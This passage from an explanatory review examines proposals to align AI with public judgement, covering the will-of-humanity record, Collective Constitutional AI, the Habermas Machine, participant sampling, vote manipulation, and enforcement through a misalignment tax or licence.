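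The experiment measured existing answers and trained no model. It is good evidence that a language model applying written rules can closely reproduce experts' judgements in this field. It did not track any users, so it does not show whether the answers made people safer or better informed.

### Why nearly everyone agreed

Konya and colleagues suspect that support was so high because they separated goals from predictions. People who disagree about what a chatbot should say may still want the same thing for its user. But the objectives were also very general, which explains the support at least as well. They included "The user avoids impulsive actions" and "The user develops a better understanding of the issue or diagnosis", which are hard to oppose. The process had also filtered out statements that any measured group disliked.

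The experts' rules were more open to dispute. One required the chatbot to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as leaving a partner. Another required it always to give users enough detail to act on its recommendations immediately. A public vote on these rules would have shown how much people still agreed once the goals became instructions.

A harder test would use cases where the objectives conflict. One set included both making users feel validated and preventing them from forming a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. If a user is convinced of a false diagnosis, reassurance may serve the first objective and damage the second. Participants ranked the objectives within each category, but the reward formula ignores their rankings and counts every objective equally when it sets the rules' weights. The experts and the formula therefore largely determined the trade-offs.

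### A model trained on public input

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles that the public had chosen. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The organisations told 1,002 US adults that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and asked them to vote on statements in Polis and add their own. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, if that many were available, before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

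The team removed or merged statements that were duplicates, offensive, unclear or out of scope, which left 275. It also removed some demands that rewriting a constitution could not meet, such as one that the AI report illegal activity. It ranked the rest by group-aware consensus, Polis's bridging score. With two opinion groups, the cut-off of 0.723 meant roughly 85% support in each.

Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the 95 highest-ranked ideas from the public. It then merged similar statements by hand, so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. The standard constitution had no such protection against repetition and used the word "harmless" six times.

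The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the standard one, with a model instead of people rating the answers. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and the two models performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model tended to reframe contentious topics positively where it might have been expected to refuse.

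Huang and colleagues showed that public input can be used in a full training process without an obvious loss of ability. They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on AI constitutions, pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. The model's lower bias doesn't prove that it did what the participants asked. The experiment also did not test the scoring of predicted effects, because participants voted on principles for how an AI should behave, and the model compared answers directly with those principles.

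### What the laboratories have adopted

OpenAI has connected public input most directly to models that people use. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave and guides their training and evaluation. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of work among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

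This is real influence on the rules for deployed models, but the company wrote the original document and decided which changes to accept. People also have less control when a survey compares their views with an existing text than when it starts from their own proposals, as the 2023 experiment largely did.

Anthropic's experiment gave the public more control over a model used for research comparison. It is not evidence that the public shaped the constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 and now uses in training.

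In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined this question in documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of models. It was often unclear who had chosen the objectives. These developers, too, rarely explained which objectives should take priority when they conflict.

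## Whether the result would speak for the public, and who would enforce it

Konya and colleagues want a record of the public's judgements with enough authority to direct governments and powerful AI systems. Opinion surveys measure what people think, but their results have no such authority. Whether the record would deserve it depends on how people reach their judgements, who takes part, what their votes change and how easily someone could rig the result.

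### Is voting on statements deliberation?

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* defines deliberation as collective when several people face a shared decision and can change their views through discourse with one another. Participants in Polis and Remesh read one another's statements, so their views can change, but they vote instead of replying. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that this format may miss the reasoning behind people's positions.

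Konya and colleagues reply that language models could restore some of the conversation, though in 2023 this was mostly speculation. A chatbot could explain the issue to each participant at their level, discuss other people's statements with them, and ask why they agree or disagree.

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses AI instead to draft a statement that a whole group might accept. Michiel Bakker, one of its lead developers, had taken part in the forum that produced the 2023 proposal. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five.

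Each person first wrote an opinion in private. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The software combined these predictions in a simulated election, using a clone-independent voting rule so that near-identical drafts could not split the vote. The participants, who never spoke to each other, ranked the top drafts, criticised the winner, and ranked a revised set.

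In each of 75 groups, an extra member wrote a rival statement and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The human writers were amateurs, and this comparison left out the round of criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

The effect on people's views is more relevant to Polis and Remesh. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap in size between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

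That last condition is quite close to voting in Polis or Remesh. It suggests that voting on other people's statements reveals existing agreement but does little to create more. The comparison is imperfect because a Remesh moderator also supplies information and asks follow-up questions. People can also deliberate well and still disagree.

A sample of 200 people, matched to the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics, then used the machine in three weekly sessions. Over those sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony and the machine does not check facts, so the shifts in opinion may not reflect better information.

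Critics have since questioned whether deliberation should aim for agreement. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises three critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what the system maximises assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that such tools take the politics out of political questions.

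Tessler and colleagues found that their machine did not simply repeat the majority view. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of the wording gave minority opinions a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But participants could not see whose opinions had shaped which sentence. Zaghouani proposes a system, not yet tested, that would let participants trace each clause to its sources, challenge it and veto the final text.

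### Who takes part

Konya and colleagues would ideally choose participants by lottery, as Ireland did for its assembly on abortion. About 100 people met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. The assembly's vote came close to the result of the 2018 referendum, but its report may have influenced that result. The match was also partly luck, because even a perfectly random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

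Where a lottery is impractical, "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" suggests weighting the results to match the population. In the 2023 policy trials, which recruited too few Hispanic people, each Hispanic participant's vote would count as about 2.7 votes. This corrects the group's share of the vote but assumes that the members who joined think like those who did not. It also can't supply the statements that absent people would have written.

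Estimated votes add another source of unequal treatment. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. The votes estimated for those people could then be less accurate, even if they took part fully.

Konya and colleagues propose that small teams in every country recruit participants for a worldwide record and help people who lack internet access. The organisers would publish each participant's approximate location so that outsiders could check the sample. The locations would show whether a province was missing, but not whether most participants in a city were rich or male.

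### Did the trials measure will?

Konya and colleagues hold that the consultations in Taiwan and Libya met their condition for measuring will, because people took part voluntarily and understood the effect of their answers. Nobody received payment, and the organisers explained who would use the results and how. Even so, participants knew only that their answers would inform officials, and could not know how a particular vote would change the outcome.

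The later trials fit the condition less well. The 2023 policy trials used paid recruits, who cost roughly $6 to $8 each to recruit. In *Deliberative Technology* (2024), Lisa Schirch, a co-author of both the proposal and those trials, describes a 2024 training workshop where Konya helped peacebuilders run Remesh dialogues with members of the US public, also recruited this way, through the research company Prolific.

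The 2023 proposal treats payment as a threat to voluntary participation, and notes that it attracts more people but doesn't necessarily make them more honest or thoughtful. The first problem is probably the smaller one, since jurors and members of citizens' assemblies often receive an allowance and few people would say that it makes their decisions involuntary.

It matters more that the results were not binding. Nobody had promised to adopt the 2023 policies, and Chain of Alignment trained no model, so by the paper's own standard, both only measured opinion. Anthropic's 2023 experiment came closer to being binding because the organisers trained a chatbot on the result, though only for research.

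Konya and colleagues need only one working system to act on the record, but somebody has to commit to that before the vote. Ireland offers a modest precedent, since its parliament had to respond to the assembly's recommendations but not adopt them.

### Bots, organised voting and persuasion

An attacker could disrupt a consultation with abuse and random votes, or quietly bias its result. Bots can do either, and so can real people who agree in advance how to vote.

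Bridging protects small groups, which makes some attacks easier and gives attackers a reason to pose as members of those groups. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a statement, 80% of every group supports it, and the smallest group has 100 members. If 60 impostors join that group and vote against the statement, support within the group falls from 80% to 50% (80 of 160). The max-min score therefore drops by 30 points, while total support falls only to about 75%.

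Averaging has a different weakness, which is that people who can state how strongly they feel can also exaggerate. Someone who mildly favours an item at 0.2 can enter 1 and count five times as much. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives this as a reason to combine rankings instead, as the Habermas Machine does.

Konya and colleagues suggest checking that participants are real people, detecting text written by AI, looking for suspicious voting patterns, and making the votes open to audit. Identity checks would probably stop the most bots but may deter people who have reason to fear being identified. Text detection can't catch a bot that only votes. Software that looks for coordinated voting must distinguish an organised campaign from a community whose members honestly agree.

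These defences also fail if someone changes what people want before they vote. Even if every participant were real and every vote sincere, the record would serve whoever had paid for the persuasion. "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" lists this as an open problem and offers no solution. Its remedy for shallow voting, a chatbot that guides each participant in private, could make the problem worse by giving the chatbot's operator a direct means of persuasion.

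Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the side the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant link. This is mildly reassuring about accidental bias in one system. They did not test what happens when an operator sets out to persuade people.

### A public record of what humanity wants

Konya and colleagues propose to publish their record of the will of humanity as a free public good. It would work as follows:

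1. A language model writes a large number of questions and predicts the answers that each would attract.
2. Software keeps the questions whose predicted answers overlap least, so that the record covers as many subjects as possible.
3. People around the world answer and vote continuously, and a model estimates the missing votes.
4. Anyone can download the votes and the estimates, and test the model that produced them.

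An international body would keep the record. An endowment would fund it, so that no funder could threaten to withdraw support, and it would have no special ties to any country. Internal checks would prevent any one person from controlling it. These safeguards would reduce the pressure on the body once it existed, but somebody would still have to provide the money, write its rules and appoint its first leaders.

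Publishing the votes would let outsiders catch a dishonest record keeper, but it would also show a repressive government which regions opposed it. Giving only voters' approximate locations would help, although a long list of one person's votes might still identify them.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* favours a single worldwide effort partly for a technical reason. Early experiments suggested that, when a model fills the gaps, the amount of usable information grows with the square of the number of votes collected. Dividing the votes equally among ten separate records would then yield much less information in total than keeping them in one. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one institutional or moral "chokepoint". Several independent records would be less precise, but if one became corrupt, the others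 might reveal it.

The closest existing project is probably Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project began in 2024. The 2023 proposal lists one of its authors, Flynn Devine, as a member of that organisation. In each round, about a thousand people from dozens of countries use Remesh to answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers, and the organisers publish the data.

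Like the proposed record, Global Dialogues is open, international and repeated, but it covers only AI, not everything people want from the future. A thousand people across 60 countries would also average only about 17 per country, too few to learn much about any one of them. And publishing the results doesn't oblige a government or an AI developer to act on them.

### Who would enforce it

Konya and colleagues rely mainly on persuasion to get governments and firms to follow the public's wishes. They would show politicians that doing so helps them win re-election, and companies that it raises profits. They expect resistance from insiders who would lose power, and concede that "more revolutionary approaches" might be necessary where leaders don't depend on the public. For a new institution, such as the government of a colony on Mars, they imagine citizens making laws through deliberative software.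 An executive that the citizens could dismiss would handle urgent decisions by consulting the record.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* suggests four routes for AI. The first is a tax equal to T = R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its measured misalignment, from 0 (perfectly aligned) to 1 (completely misaligned). A system that earned $10 billion with a misalignment of 0.2 would owe $2 billion.

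The tax could be severe because it falls on revenue rather than profit. If the same system cost $9 billion to run, any misalignment above 0.1 would produce a loss. But revenue is a poor measure of a free model's impact, so a developer that gave a dangerous model away would owe nothing. Governments would also need to be able to collect the tax, preferably in every country a developer might move to.

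A licence would instead ban the release of powerful systems that scored below a set level of alignment. Governments could imprison offenders and demand higher scores from more capable systems. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* warns that large companies might shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Like the tax, a licence would not bind a state that builds AI for itself, and it would be hard to apply to a loose international group of volunteers.

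The third route is to build the winning system oneself. Konya and colleagues call this the only way to guarantee that an aligned system wins the race to superhuman AI, since it doesn't depend on rivals obeying a law. It would take enormous resources and a system whose alignment improves with its abilities. They have proposed such a system but not demonstrated one. This route would also leave enforcement to the winner, who could stop following the public's wishes.

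The last route is a worldwide deliberation on AI policy, supported by a body such as the United Nations. It could begin without a score for misalignment, and it might produce a tax or a licence with broad public backing. But governments, including those with the most to gain from ignoring the result, would still have to adopt it.

Both the tax and the licence require a measure of misalignment that companies, governments and the public all trust. The measure would combine estimated votes, predictions of what an AI system's actions will cause, and an aggregation function that the paper does not specify. A different function could change a tax bill or make a company lose its licence. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, each hundredth of a point of measured misalignment would add $100 million in tax. Companies would have a strong incentive to train their systems for the test and to lobby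 whoever ran it.

Konya and colleagues suggest spending $10 billion to $100 billion a year on the whole programme. They base this range on guesses about how much of the energy people use serves humanity's will.

### Objections to the aim itself

Aviv Ovadya supports the proposal's general direction but published several reservations in its appendix. He cautions that the phrase "the will of humanity" could suggest that humanity is a single agent with coherent goals, and that people might treat a signal gathered mainly by polling as sufficient, even without the context and exchange of a democratic process. He also cautions that talk of winning an AI race could do harm. This last reservation applies to the third route, which could encourage the competition that makes a careful public process difficult.

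Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, raise a similar worry about treating people as one agent. They argue that averaging preferences hides legitimate disagreement and can erase minority views, producing a model that fits nobody in particular. The will matrix partly avoids this by keeping each person's judgements separate, so an AI system could detect that a community is divided. But the problem returns when the system reduces those judgements to a single score.

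A more basic objection is that even a perfect record of what people want would not show what is right. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that alignment should use preferences as evidence but not as its final standard. Preferences may rest on false information, depend on a question's wording, or reflect what people have learned to accept under oppression. A discriminatory policy, for example, would still be unjust if most people supported it.

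Deliberation can correct some false beliefs, and bridging can block some discrimination. Suppose 90% of a population fully supports a policy that harms the other 10%, who all oppose it. On a scale from -1 to 1, its average support is 0.8, but its max-min score is zero if the organisers count the minority as a group. However, a privileged minority could use the same protection to block the repeal of an unjust law that benefits it.

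The best reply to Neuman is that any other standard also needs someone to interpret it. If experts or an AI company may overrule the public in the name of justice, the public needs some way to challenge them. Neuman accepts that alignment requires a procedure for evaluating preferences and settling conflicts, and public deliberation could be part of that procedure.

In constitutional democracies, voters choose policies, while courts protect certain rights from the majority. An AI system could follow the public record within similar limits. This would be easier to defend than following the record without limits, but it would change the original proposal, because the will of humanity would no longer be the only target. People would also need a separate way to decide which rights that will could not override.
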